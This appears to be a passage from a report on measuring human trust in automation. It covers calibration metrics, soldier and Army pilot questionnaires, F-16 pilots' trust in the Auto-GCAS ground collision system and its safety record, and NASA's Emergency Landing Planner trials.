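| Letting the system run without stepping in | Trust | The operator was too busy to do anything else |
| Following an alert or recommendation | Trust | The operator had already reached the same conclusion |
| Cross-checking the system's output | Distrust | The operator had time to spare, or a procedure required it |
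| Handing the system a task that the operator could do | Trust | The task was dull |
| Deciding quickly about a recommendation | Trust | The case was easy |
| Responding slowly to an event that the system should have handled | Trust | The operator was tired |

Trust affects the two timing measures in opposite ways. Someone who trusts a planner accepts its advice quickly but reacts slowly when it fails, because they were not watching it. Kohn and colleagues report mixed evidence for the slower reaction.

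Researchers can design experiments to rule out some of the other explanations. For compliance, they can ask people for their own answer first and then count only the cases where the machine disagreed. A pilot who has already chosen the farther airport shows no trust by accepting a planner's recommendation of it. For cross-checking, they can penalize each check. One experiment imposed a 30-second penalty so that people checked only when they had a reason to.

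Even with a well-designed measure, how much people rely on a machine can differ from how much they trust it. Lee and Moray, who studied operators of a simulated process plant in the 1990s, proposed that people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job themselves. On this account, a nervous novice may rely heavily on a machine they barely trust, while an expert may override one they trust a good deal. Workload and risk also influence the choice, as does boredom, according to Porter and Fealing.

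Kohn and colleagues call this the inverse problem because the researcher has to work backwards from an act to its cause. The Pentagon's 2024 guidance on testing human-systems integration calls it "reverse inference".

Accepting a machine's recommendation is much better evidence of trust when people are free to do something else. Suppose that half of a group of operators trust a planner. Under time pressure, 90 percent of those who trust it accept a given recommendation, but so do 60 percent of those who don't, because they have no time to work out an alternative. Among the operators who accept, the share who trust the planner is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30), or 60 percent, so seeing an operator accept raises an observer's estimate only from 50 to 60 percent. On a quiet day, distrustful operators might accept only 20 percent of the time. If trusting operators still accepted 90 percent of the time,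 the share would be 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or 82 percent.

Experiments confirm that people's trust ratings do not always match their behaviour. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reports that the two generally correlate positively, but that the strength of the correlation varies widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes one study that found a strong relationship and another in which people answered comprehension questions with the help of a chatbot. In the second study, participants' stated trust differed so much from their use of the chatbot's answers that the researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

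The Pentagon guidance advises testers to combine behaviour with surveys and interviews, and Kohn and colleagues also recommend pairing behaviour with self-report. An interview can reveal that a crew left a system on because their commander had ordered it. However, people do not always know why they acted as they did, and a soldier may be reluctant to tell a tester that they weren't paying attention. If the three kinds of evidence conflict, the tester still has to find out why.

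If a safety argument depends only on how often pilots obey a warning, testers can measure that directly without asking whether the pilots trust it. Trust matters when someone wants to know whether pilots will keep obeying the warning at the same rate, for example after a run of false alarms or once the airline relaxes its rules.

### Gaze and physiology

Researchers hope to use bodily signals to measure trust continuously, without asking people questions. Eye tracking is the best established of these methods. A camera records how often and how long a person looks at the automation's part of the display, and researchers take more looking as a sign of less trust. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, cite an experiment in which people spent longer watching a self-parking system that they also reported trusting less.

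Gaze works as a measure of trust because it is a form of cross-checking, but like other cross-checking, it can have causes other than distrust. Instructors teach pilots to scan their instruments whether or not they trust them, and a cluttered display takes longer to read. To use gaze as evidence, a tester would have to compare the same pilots on the same display in two sessions, one where the system performs well and one where it performs badly.

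The other signals are further removed from trust. Electrodes on the hand measure skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports an association between lower conductance and higher trust. The idea is that a trusted partner makes a task less stressful. But conductance also rises with excitement or a heavy workload, and a cockpit emergency involves both. Heart rate has the same problem. Another team recorded heart rate, behaviour and ratings for people in a self-driving golf cart and found little agreement among the three measures. Kohn and colleagues advise against using either signal as a primary measure of trust.

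Stites and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories looked for a marker of trust in the brain. Participants watched a simulated machine-learning model identify the middle letter in rows such as HHSHH. One version of the model was right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's response to each of the model's mistakes. The researchers expected an early response, which normally follows an error within a fraction of a second, to vary with the kind of mistake, but it did not. A second response appeared after errors but was the same size for both versions. Only a third, later response was larger when the more reliable version made a mistake.

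That later response seems to reflect surprise, which is related to trust but distinct from it. A person can be surprised by an error without relying on the system, and these participants only watched. The link with their trust ratings was also weak. In one condition, with an unreliable and biased model, people with smaller late responses reported more trust, whereas an earlier study of the same kind had found more trust among people with larger responses of a different type. Certifiers could not use such a signal until it is clear whether a larger response indicates more trust or less.

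Stites and colleagues also explained the model's bias to some participants beforehand, but not to others. The explanation changed neither the brain responses nor the trust ratings, and the researchers suggest that people form trust mainly by watching how a system performs. This was a short laboratory task with nothing at risk, so it does not refute the case for transparency in a cockpit.

### Calculating calibration

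None of these measures shows by itself whether someone trusts a system *too much*. Calibration compares a person's trust with the machine's reliability, and a trust rating has no natural equivalent in an error rate. If users' trust in a planner averages 5.4 on a seven-point scale and the planner is right 80 percent of the time, nobody can say whether 5.4 is too high.

One solution is to ask operators to estimate the machine's accuracy in the same units used to measure it. If a pilot thinks an automated planner is right 95 percent of the time and the true figure is 80, the pilot's estimate is 15 points too high. This is easy, but it measures only a belief about accuracy, and Kohn and colleagues caution against treating such beliefs as the whole of trust.

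The other solution is to count how often operators accept bad advice and reject good advice, as in the landing-planner example. As general rates, these are:

- overreliance rate = incorrect outputs accepted ÷ all incorrect outputs
- underreliance rate = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs

In an invented example, two operators each see 100 outputs, 80 of which are correct. Both score 5.4 on the scale of Jian and colleagues.

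| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 76 | 60 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 4 | 20 |
| Incorrect outputs accepted | 14 | 2 |
| Incorrect outputs rejected | 6 | 18 |
| Underreliance rate | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% | 20 ÷ 80 = 25% |
| Overreliance rate | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% | 2 ÷ 20 = 10% |

The operators have the same trust score but make very different mistakes. A accepts most of the machine's errors, while B rejects nearly all of them but also rejects a quarter of its correct outputs. A makes 82 right decisions and B makes 78, counting both correct outputs accepted and incorrect outputs rejected. However, A makes 12 more harmful acceptances than B, and B makes 16 more needless rejections than A. B is therefore the safer operator if a harmful acceptance is more than 16 ÷ 12, or about 1.3, times as bad as a needless rejection, and accepting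 an unsafe runway would be far worse than that.

An overall acceptance rate that matches the machine's accuracy does not show that an operator can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. A third operator who accepted 80 of the 100 outputs at random would appear perfectly calibrated, because the machine is right 80 percent of the time. On average, though, this operator would accept 64 of the 80 correct outputs and 16 of the 20 incorrect ones, an overreliance rate of 80 percent. A simple check is to subtract the acceptance rate for incorrect outputs from the rate for correct ones. The difference is 65 percentage points for B, 25 for A and zero for the operator who chooses at random.

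The main practical difficulty is that the calculation requires many machine errors. A's overreliance rate is based on only 20 cases, so its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 46 to 88 percent. If the machine were right 99 percent of the time, a tester would need about 2,000 outputs to see 20 natural errors. The tester can plant errors to save time, but operators who see many errors will become more cautious, so the test will understate their overreliance in service.

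Outside a simulator, researchers often cannot tell whether a person was right to accept or reject a machine's advice. When a pilot rejects a landing planner's advice and lands safely elsewhere, nobody learns what would have happened at the recommended airport.

### Questionnaires for soldiers and Army pilots

Most of the evidence so far comes from students, online volunteers and descriptions of consumer products. An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal, with support from a Pentagon centre for measuring calibrated trust, sought better evidence about trust in armed robots and drones. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that general questionnaires miss what is particular about trusting a weapon in battle. They collected data from 114 soldiers at six events.

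| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks with no robots, then with those expected by 2030 and by 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched four drone systems, handled the equipment and heard how it could fail |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Fought with a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought practice battles over three weeks with simulated munitions |
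| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18) or worked with a robot that fired live rounds (6) |

The laboratory wrote its own survey with help from experienced soldiers at West Point. The questions compared the machine with a "battle buddy" in tasks where a mistake could kill someone, such as staying concealed, providing covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. Soldiers answered on five-point scales, marked statements true or false, and wrote short answers.

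Mezzacappa and colleagues then ran a factor analysis on the answers from three of the events, with 67 participants in total. Factor analysis identifies groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, on the assumption that each group reflects one underlying attitude. If the survey measured trust cleanly, answers to the trust questions should have moved together and in the same direction.

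The researchers found four groups of questions. One concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, one concerned danger and negligence, and one concerned how the device compared with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positively worded questions about trust that, oddly, ran in the opposite direction to the rest of the model. The researchers concluded that this version may not measure trust clearly, and they partly blamed confusing questions, including some that covered two things at once.

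The researchers deserve credit for reporting this result, which is informative even with so few soldiers. The separate group for danger resembles the split between trust and distrust in Jian and colleagues' scale. The comparison with a soldier may measure something else. A platoon leader might rate a robot far below a human comrade and still gladly send it into a building first, because losing it would matter less. Questions about real combat tasks make a survey more relevant, but the researchers still have to test whether those questions measure trust.

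Researchers also collected material at the events that no questionnaire could provide. They lived with the units for a month, fixed cameras and recorders to operators' uniforms, and filmed the planning, the missions and the reviews afterwards. At the live-fire event, they assigned soldiers to groups that saw the drone succeed to different degrees, the kind of comparison needed to tell whether trust follows performance. That exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The robot malfunctioned too, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it completed a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues were still analysing the data when they published, and did not report whether the soldiers' trust fell.

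Other researchers are also trying to tie questions to a particular task. Lee (2025) presented early results for a measure called "responsivity", meant to help test engineers quickly assess how well an AI system supports people's work in a given task. Scores were higher in the condition designed to be more responsive, and questions that named the machine and the task were easier to interpret. Some participants in the online pilot appeared to have copied and pasted their answers, which can make results unreliable even when the questionnaire is good.

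Hicks (2023) developed the Aviation Systems – Trust Survey for Army pilots in *A generalizable method and case application for development and use*, a doctoral dissertation at Mississippi State University. Hicks collected factors that earlier studies had linked to trust, then used the Analytic Hierarchy Process to find which mattered most to the pilots. In this method, people compare two factors at a time and state how much more important one is than the other, and their answers are converted into weights. For example, if pilots judged reliability three times as important as ease of understanding and six times as important as appearance, the weights would be about 67, 22 and 11 percent.

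Hicks then tried the survey on pilots in test scenarios, used factor analysis to settle its final form, and interviewed Army test experts about how to use it. The finished package contains instructions, definitions and a recommended remedy for each kind of low score. The remedies make it more practical than the other questionnaires, because a test team could act on the results. However, the pairwise comparisons show only what pilots believe affects their trust, which may differ from what actually changes it. Hicks also left open whether the survey would suit other groups in the Army.

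A more serious problem is the survey's purpose, which is to identify and correct "trust deficiencies". A low score is a deficiency only if the system deserves more trust, so a test team would have to compare each score with the system's measured performance before choosing a remedy.

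## What did the F-16's ground collision system show about pilots' trust?

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, pulls it clear and hands it back to the pilot. Studies of trust in Auto-GCAS avoid a common weakness of laboratory research, because their participants were pilots whose lives could depend on the system. The US Air Force put it into the fleet in September 2014 (Lachance, 2015, *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*), so the pilots' opinions can also be compared with its service record.

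The system addresses controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. This can happen when a pilot blacks out under high acceleration, becomes disoriented or concentrates too hard on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

### How the system works

Auto-GCAS runs in the background throughout a flight. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe its operation in five steps:

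1. The software uses the navigation system to find the aircraft's position on a digital terrain map.
2. It projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby terrain, based on the aircraft's position and current manoeuvre.
4. It compares the projected path with the profile to see whether a collision is imminent.
5. If one is, it flies a recovery at the last moment and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

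The system rapidly rolls the aircraft to wings level, then pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times heavier than normal. It rolls first because a hard pull while upside down would steer the aircraft into the ground. The software times the recovery by modeling it and checking how narrowly the aircraft would clear the terrain.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre while training with the Arizona Air National Guard. As the F-16 dropped towards the ground, the system rolled it upright and began to pull up. The student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder.

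Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that pilots can override the system and also switch it on or off during operations. The system can recover the aircraft without any action from the pilot, even if the pilot is unconscious. But it can do so only if the pilot has left it on, so pilots' trust was important to its developers.

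### Why avoiding collisions came last

The developers followed three design rules, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Avoiding collisions ranks last among the system's priorities because a system that pulled up early as a precaution would ruin low-level attack runs, and pilots would soon switch it off. An unexpected pull-up can also be dangerous itself, for example if another aircraft is flying close above. Niedober and colleagues credit this ranking with much of the system's success in earning trust.

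Because the rules put "do not impede" above "avoid collision", the developers accepted that the system would sometimes act too late, or not at all, when a more intrusive design would have saved the aircraft. They therefore needed to know how late the system could act and still prevent a collision, and how early it could act without pilots objecting.

### The nuisance budget

A nuisance activation is an alert or takeover that the pilot judges unnecessary or too early. The Auto-GCAS team defined "too early" by time. Earlier work had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide because a height that is comfortable in level flight may be too low to recover from a steep dive.

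The team measured that time in 1997, in flight tests with Sweden. Test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and started their own recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated how anxious they had felt at that moment, which helped the engineers spot cases where a pilot had pulled up sooner or later than intended.

The team concluded from these flights that pilots would accept a takeover if it was aggressive and timely. An aggressive recovery used much of the aircraft's available manoeuvring ability. A timely one started no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which such a recovery would just clear the ground. Those 1.5 seconds are the nuisance budget. The same time limit can apply to other aircraft types because the recovery calculation already includes how well a particular aircraft manoeuvres.

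In an invented example, an F-16 is descending at 150 metres per second and needs 450 metres of height for a full recovery, including the roll. The system must therefore start the recovery no lower than 450 metres above the ground. Taking over more than 1.5 seconds before that point would be a nuisance. The aircraft descends 225 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the recovery has to start between 675 and 450 metres.

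The system also has to allow for errors in its map, its position and its model of the recovery. If together these can make its estimate of the remaining height wrong by up to 90 metres either way, it must start the recovery at an estimated 540 metres to be sure of clearing the ground. The true height will then be between 450 and 630 metres, which is always acceptable. If the error could be as large as 150 metres, the system would have to start at an estimated 600 metres, and the true height could be anything from 450 to 750 metres. Some takeovers would then come two seconds before the last moment, and pilots would object. The budget therefore also determines how accurate the map, sensors and recovery model have to be.

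A better warning could not have solved the problem. Niedober and colleagues report that even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently. In the example, a warning would have to sound at 750 metres, half a second before the pilot would think any action was necessary. A warning that early is always a nuisance, and no warning helps a pilot who has lost consciousness. An Air Force study of 2005–06 found that the rate of these crashes in fighter and attack aircraft had not changed despite numerous ground warning systems.

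The tests measured the point at which a takeover would begin to annoy an alert pilot, which is narrower than trust. But they turned pilots' behaviour into a number that engineers could design to and testers could check, which the 2017 procedure for certifying trust does not do. The choice of test pilots probably made little difference to the result, because a less confident pilot would tend to pull up sooner and would already be climbing by the time the system was due to act.

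Nuisance has remained a criterion in later work. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (2025) evaluated a version for light aircraft on the protection it gave and the nuisance it caused.

### What test pilots thought

Fighter pilots fiercely resisted Auto-GCAS during its long development, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), slides from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators. Between 2012 and 2014, researchers from California State University, NASA and the Air Force studied how people who had worked on the system came to trust it.

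Their main sample was 15 experimental test pilots, 14 men and one woman, aged 28 to 65. All had flown with Auto-GCAS and had a median of two and a half years' experience with it. The pilots completed an online questionnaire and then gave interviews of about 20 to 60 minutes. The researchers also watched test missions and joined the pilots at conferences and meals to understand a small professional group that outsiders seldom study.

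In the analysis by Lyons and colleagues, pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They did not want automation to interfere with a mission, and they became much more accepting once they saw that it would not. Experiencing the system's reliability for themselves also built trust, as did its use of a manoeuvre they learn in training, a wings-level, 5-g pull-up.

Koltai, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, found that pilots' trust also depended on who built a system and who presented it. Some pilots who had not yet flown with the system trusted it more because they thought highly of its engineers. Pilots were more willing to trust a new technology when another pilot presented it than when a manager or an engineer did. Both are reasonable shortcuts, but they could raise trust in a bad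 system with a respected team behind it.

After one crash, people spread a rumour that Auto-GCAS did not work, although the aircraft did not have it. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used a different system. A questionnaire would record these pilots' trust or distrust without showing that it was based on the wrong system.

Eleven of the test pilots plotted their trust in the system against its capability as they perceived it. A diagonal line represented perfect calibration. Most pilots began below the line, which indicated undertrust, and moved closer to it with experience, but finished slightly below it. Koltai and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as healthy scepticism. The graph is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks, because each pilot supplied both values. A pilot who greatly overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly would still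 have been on the line.

The pilots were less attached to manual control than their profession's reputation suggests. Most were comfortable with level 7 on a ten-level scale of automation, where the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. When Niedober and colleagues asked 15 Auto-GCAS engineers the same question, 80 percent also chose level 7.

Some pilots, however, thought Auto-GCAS would be good for their colleagues but that they would not need it themselves. This could lead to disuse even among pilots who think the system works perfectly. A questionnaire about its reliability would not detect the problem, because these pilots doubt they will ever make the mistake it corrects.

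Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people who had helped develop and test the system might view it favourably, and that interviews without an experiment cannot show what causes trust. The findings are most useful as a list of things to check with ordinary squadron pilots.

### What squadron pilots thought

The first large check was a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, which researchers conducted shortly after the system entered service. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model to Integration of the Automatic Ground*, a doctoral dissertation by Richardson (2017), analyzed the data using the technology acceptance model, which predicts that people will use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. A later article on the data, *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), reported that perceived usefulness was strongly related to use of Auto-GCAS,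 and that perceived ease of use was moderately related to perceived usefulness.

That makes sense for a system that requires nothing of the pilot in normal flight. Little about it is difficult, so pilots mainly have to judge whether it is worth having on. But a single survey cannot show whether pilots leave Auto-GCAS on because they consider it useful, or come to consider it useful after flying with it on and having no trouble.

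The survey also asked about trust, which varied with the pilots' characteristics, their situation and what they had learned about the system. This broadly agrees with laboratory research. Only about 12 percent of the pilots, or some 17 people, had experienced an activation. The rest judged the system from training, other pilots' stories and flights on which it had done nothing. Doing nothing is important evidence of good performance for a system whose second rule is not to impede, but it doesn't show that the recovery will work.

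Lachance describes a four-year plan for a field study of the system in squadrons, with visits to bases including Hill, Shaw, Aviano in Italy, and Osan and Kunsan in South Korea. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reported the first year's results. The researchers used semi-structured interviews, which cover set topics but allow follow-up questions. The topics included how pilots' opinions had developed, how well they understood the system and whether it had changed their behaviour.

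Pilots generally received the system well, and Ho and colleagues judged their trust in it appropriate. Reports of saved lives contributed to that trust. Pilots also tended to blame faults on hardware, which can be correct. But this can also give the system a better reputation than it deserves, because pilots depend on the hardware and software together, and a sensor fault is no better for them than a software fault.

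In an unexpected finding, pilots told the researchers that activations did not harm their reputations, even though an activation could suggest to the rest of the squadron that a pilot had nearly flown into the ground. Pilots therefore had one less possible reason to switch the system off.

"Trusted appropriately" is a judgement based on what pilots said, so it is weaker evidence than measured rates of overreliance and underreliance would be. Activations are too rare for researchers to calculate those rates, and a pilot seldom has time to decide whether to accept an activation.

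Lyons, Ho and others also compared novice and experienced F-16 pilots in 2017. They expected novices to trust the system more and to be more prone to complacency. Test pilots in the earlier interviews had predicted that a younger, "Nintendo" generation would accept Auto-GCAS more readily. The two groups reported about the same trust, but the novices showed more potential for complacency. The comparison suggests that pilots with similar trust scores can still differ in their potential for complacency, which matters more for safety.

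### The chevrons

One disagreement was about two chevrons on the head-up display, the glass in front of the pilot that shows flight information over the view outside. When Auto-GCAS detects a possible collision, the chevrons appear at the left and right and move towards each other. They meet when 1.5 seconds remain, and the pull-up begins.

The chevrons are a simple form of transparency, and test pilots said they made the system's behaviour easier to anticipate. A pilot who sees them closing can also recover manually before the system activates. But the chevrons continuously show how close the aircraft is to the last point at which it can avoid the ground, and an aggressive pilot could use that information to fly lower.

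Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that having Auto-GCAS would change the way they flew, and one had already been more comfortable flying lower because of it. Test pilots who worked on development typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested aircraft for operational use typically wanted them on. In the later field study, Ho and colleagues again found that the anticipation cue could change operational flying.

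One danger is that some pilots may overtrust the system and believe it will always save them. But the chevrons could reduce safety even if pilots' trust were perfectly calibrated, because a pilot who knows exactly what the system can do might trade some of the added protection for lower, more effective attacks. Lyons and colleagues note that the design assumes pilots will fly as they did before they had Auto-GCAS. Estimates of its benefit based on past accidents depend on the same assumption.

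Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment in which some pilots would fly with the chevrons and others without. Researchers would compare changes in altitude and measure trust, perceived risk and attitudes to safety. This design could separate an increase in trust from a change in flying, which interviews cannot do reliably. The interviews support the more limited conclusion that the chevrons helped test pilots trust the system and gave some of them reason to worry about how others would use it.

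### The safety record

Before the Air Force adopted the system, a test programme at Edwards Air Force Base flew 141 hours and completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries, ending with flights over Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

These totals are much better evidence about rescues than about unwanted takeovers. If all 1,600 recoveries had succeeded, and each were an independent trial, testers could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate in similar conditions was below about 0.2 percent. If there had been no unwanted takeovers in the 141 hours, they could be equally confident only that the rate was below about one every 47 hours. Evidence that the system obeys its first two rules therefore has to come largely from analysis, other tests and long service.

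Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the best-known performance figure, stating that the system can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 crashes of this type. Lyons and colleagues describe the figure more cautiously, as a design aim of preventing up to 98 percent of historical incidents. The figure therefore mainly measures how many past accidents the design covers, and does not give the chance that a particular aircraft's system will be on and working when its pilot needs it.

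The F-35 received the system in 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. Lockheed Martin expects the system to protect more than 3,200 F-35s eventually, and cites a programme office estimate that it will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's life.

The latest dated count of saves appeared on 2 December 2026 in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a report that Israel will install Auto-GCAS on its own F-16s. It attributes the count to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary. Published totals vary with their date:

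| Date of the count | Source | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Air & Space Forces Magazine | Not stated | 4 |
| Between July 2020 and summer 2022 | Air Force Research Laboratory | 10 | 11 |
| Undated | Air Force Research Laboratory | 11 | 12 |
| Undated | Lockheed Martin | 12 | 13 |
| 2 December 2026 | NEWSru.co.il | 12 | At least 13 |

The slow growth after 2020 may mean that there were few further saves, or that Lockheed Martin is still quoting an old total. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16. The number of pilots saved has already passed that forecast.

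Counting an incident as a save means judging what would have happened without the system. That is easy when the pilot was unconscious, as in the Arizona case, and harder when a disoriented pilot might have recovered a second later. Several independent saves of unconscious pilots would be enough to show that the system prevents deaths.

The number of saves would not show how often Auto-GCAS fails to prevent a crash. Kevin Price, an Air Force Research Laboratory expert, said the system had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 models that first received it. To confirm this, investigators would also have to count the crashes of equipped aircraft in which a pilot had switched the system off, the system had failed or the situation was outside its design.

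NAVAIR (2025), the US Navy's aviation command, reports that the Navy and Marine Corps lost several F/A-18 Hornets, which lacked the system, between 2010 and 2016, and that the F-16 saves prompted the Marines to seek something similar. In its 2026 budget request, the Navy said Auto-GCAS could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

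EurAsian Times (2026) reported that an EA-18G Growler, a Navy electronic warfare jet, hit a mountainside near Mount Rainier on a training flight in October 2024, killing both crew members. The Navy had not yet begun to install Auto-GCAS on Growlers. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that plan only in September 2026. Whether the system would have saved the crew depends on the jet's final flight path and whether they would have had it switched on.

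### What the approval rested on

The Air Force adopted Auto-GCAS because of arguments about accidents and money. In 2003 the Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. The 2005–06 study concluded that fighter aircraft could meet this goal only with Auto-GCAS. A Pentagon safety council then provided $2.5 million to start the programme that readied the system for production.

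Mapes, who wrote that study, calculated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for most of the Air Force's fighters, says this research led to the software's approval. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, likewise writes that the prospect of saving money by reducing accidents ultimately convinced the Pentagon.

Acceptance by pilots and commanders still affected the case for Auto-GCAS. Some decision-makers believed that good pilots do not crash, and combat systems often took priority over safety systems for funding. Koltai and colleagues report that advocates therefore presented the system as improving combat capability as well as safety. That claim was credible because Auto-GCAS had no nuisance activations, which would have reduced combat capability by interrupting attacks.

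The larger trust studies came too late to support the system's approval. Lachance reports that the Air Force put the system into the fleet in September 2014 and that researchers released the large survey in April 2015. The field study in the squadrons also came after the system entered the fleet. Researchers had interviewed test pilots earlier, but Lachance describes the practical result as a set of questions for the field study, and the papers on the interviews offer lessons for designers. The published history gives no sign that approval rested on trust research, and none of these accounts mentions a trust score or a required level of trust among the reasons for approval. The Air Force's airworthiness files may record pilots' acceptance in other terms.

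Evidence from pilots did shape the system in a more practical way. The 1997 flights made pilots' comfort limit a core design requirement, and the later studies gave the Air Force a way to look for pilots' misunderstandings and their reasons for switching the system off. Requiring evidence of squadron pilots' trust before approval would have been difficult in any case, because even after the system was in service, almost nine in ten surveyed pilots had never felt it take control.

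## What did trials of flight-planning aids find?

A flight-planning aid recommends where to land or which route to fly. At least in a simulator, its users have many more chances to accept or reject its output than F-16 pilots have with Auto-GCAS. From 2010, NASA tested two related aids with airline pilots, mainly to find out whether explanations raised trust. European researchers have since run similar trials, including one in which the recommended airport was a poor choice.

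### How the Emergency Landing Planner works

In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and the aircraft lost all its hydraulic fluid, which left the crew without normal control. An instructor on board steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 185 of the 296 people survived the crash landing. Such accidents led researchers to develop adaptive controllers, software that helps a pilot regain control of a damaged aircraft. The pilot must then decide where to land, and *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft* (Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues, 2009) describes a program that helps with this decision.

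The planner uses the damaged aircraft's position, speed and altitude, and the range of speeds, bank angles and descent rates it can still manage. It also uses data on nearby runways, terrain, storms, icing, cloud and visibility. The planner rules out routes blocked by terrain and treats bad weather as added risk. It estimates the chance of success for each stage of the flight, then converts the chance of failure into expected deaths on board and on the ground.

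For a stretch of *D* nautical miles through weather of severity *S*, from 1 (light) to 5 (extreme), the chance of keeping control is:

(*p* × 0.9^*S*)^*D*

Here *p* is the chance that the aircraft stays under control for one mile in clear air. For an undamaged aircraft *p* is about 1, so the chance of staying under control for a mile in extreme weather is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. Meuleau and colleagues thought this might be too low, but it steers the planner away from storms.

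Low cloud and poor visibility reduce the score for an approach. The planner allows about 40 feet of runway for each knot of ground speed at touchdown. A damaged airliner that has to approach at 170 knots would need 6,000 feet of runway with a 20-knot headwind but 7,200 feet with a 10-knot tailwind, so the wind can matter more than a longer runway.

The designers wanted a rough ranking and did not intend to show pilots these numbers. To allow for further damage, they initially multiplied the chance of success by 0.99 for every nautical mile. This is sensible for ranking because it favours nearby airports, but over 80 miles it leaves only a 45 percent chance of keeping control, which is hard to believe as a forecast. Later experiments nevertheless showed pilots a percentage of this general kind on their screens.

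By 2010 the planner could search a network of about 100,000 route segments and produce a ranked list in under six seconds. The crew saw the list on the small keypad display that airliners already use for route planning. Each entry gave the airport, runway, runway length, distance and bearing, with codes for the main risks, such as CE for low cloud. When the crew selected an entry, the navigation display showed its route as a dashed line, and they could fly, edit or ignore that route.

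### What happened when crews flew with it

In *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment* (2011), Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues put five airline crews in a full-motion simulator for two days each. The crews handled wing or tail damage using one of three aids: the full planner, a ranked list that ignored weather along the route, or a plain list of nearby airports.

In poor weather, crews generally decided faster with the planner. In a few difficult cases, they took more than 20 minutes with the plain list and four to five minutes with the planner. In mild weather the planner had no measurable benefit, although pilots still preferred it.

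Several crews chose a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs, which the planner ranked low because of blowing snow and a strong crosswind. Almost all of them crashed in the simulator. Crews that chose the top-ranked runway, which was only 7,000 feet long but had a strong headwind, generally landed safely. This is good evidence for the ranking in that scenario, because the simulator determined the outcome independently of the planner's risk score.

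The trial also exposed faults in the planner. It gave too little weight to crosswinds when the rudder was damaged, and it did not account for rough ground near the approach path. A pilot who rejected its advice for either reason might have been right. The researchers could not calculate reliable rates of good and bad acceptance because there were only five crews, who became familiar with the scenarios over the two days.

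### The first test of explanations

Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, suggested that crews might have avoided the riskier runways if they had known how risky they were. They tested explanations on 12 commercial pilots, using a slideshow on a computer with no time limit. Each pilot ranked landing options in six diversions around Denver, two at each level of explanation:

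- Control showed the weather, runway details, airport facilities and a map of the route.
- Value added the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt.
- Logic added reasons, such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing.

The researchers shuffled the options so that pilots could not infer the planner's ranking from the order. Trust was significantly higher with Logic than with Control, and all 12 pilots preferred Logic.

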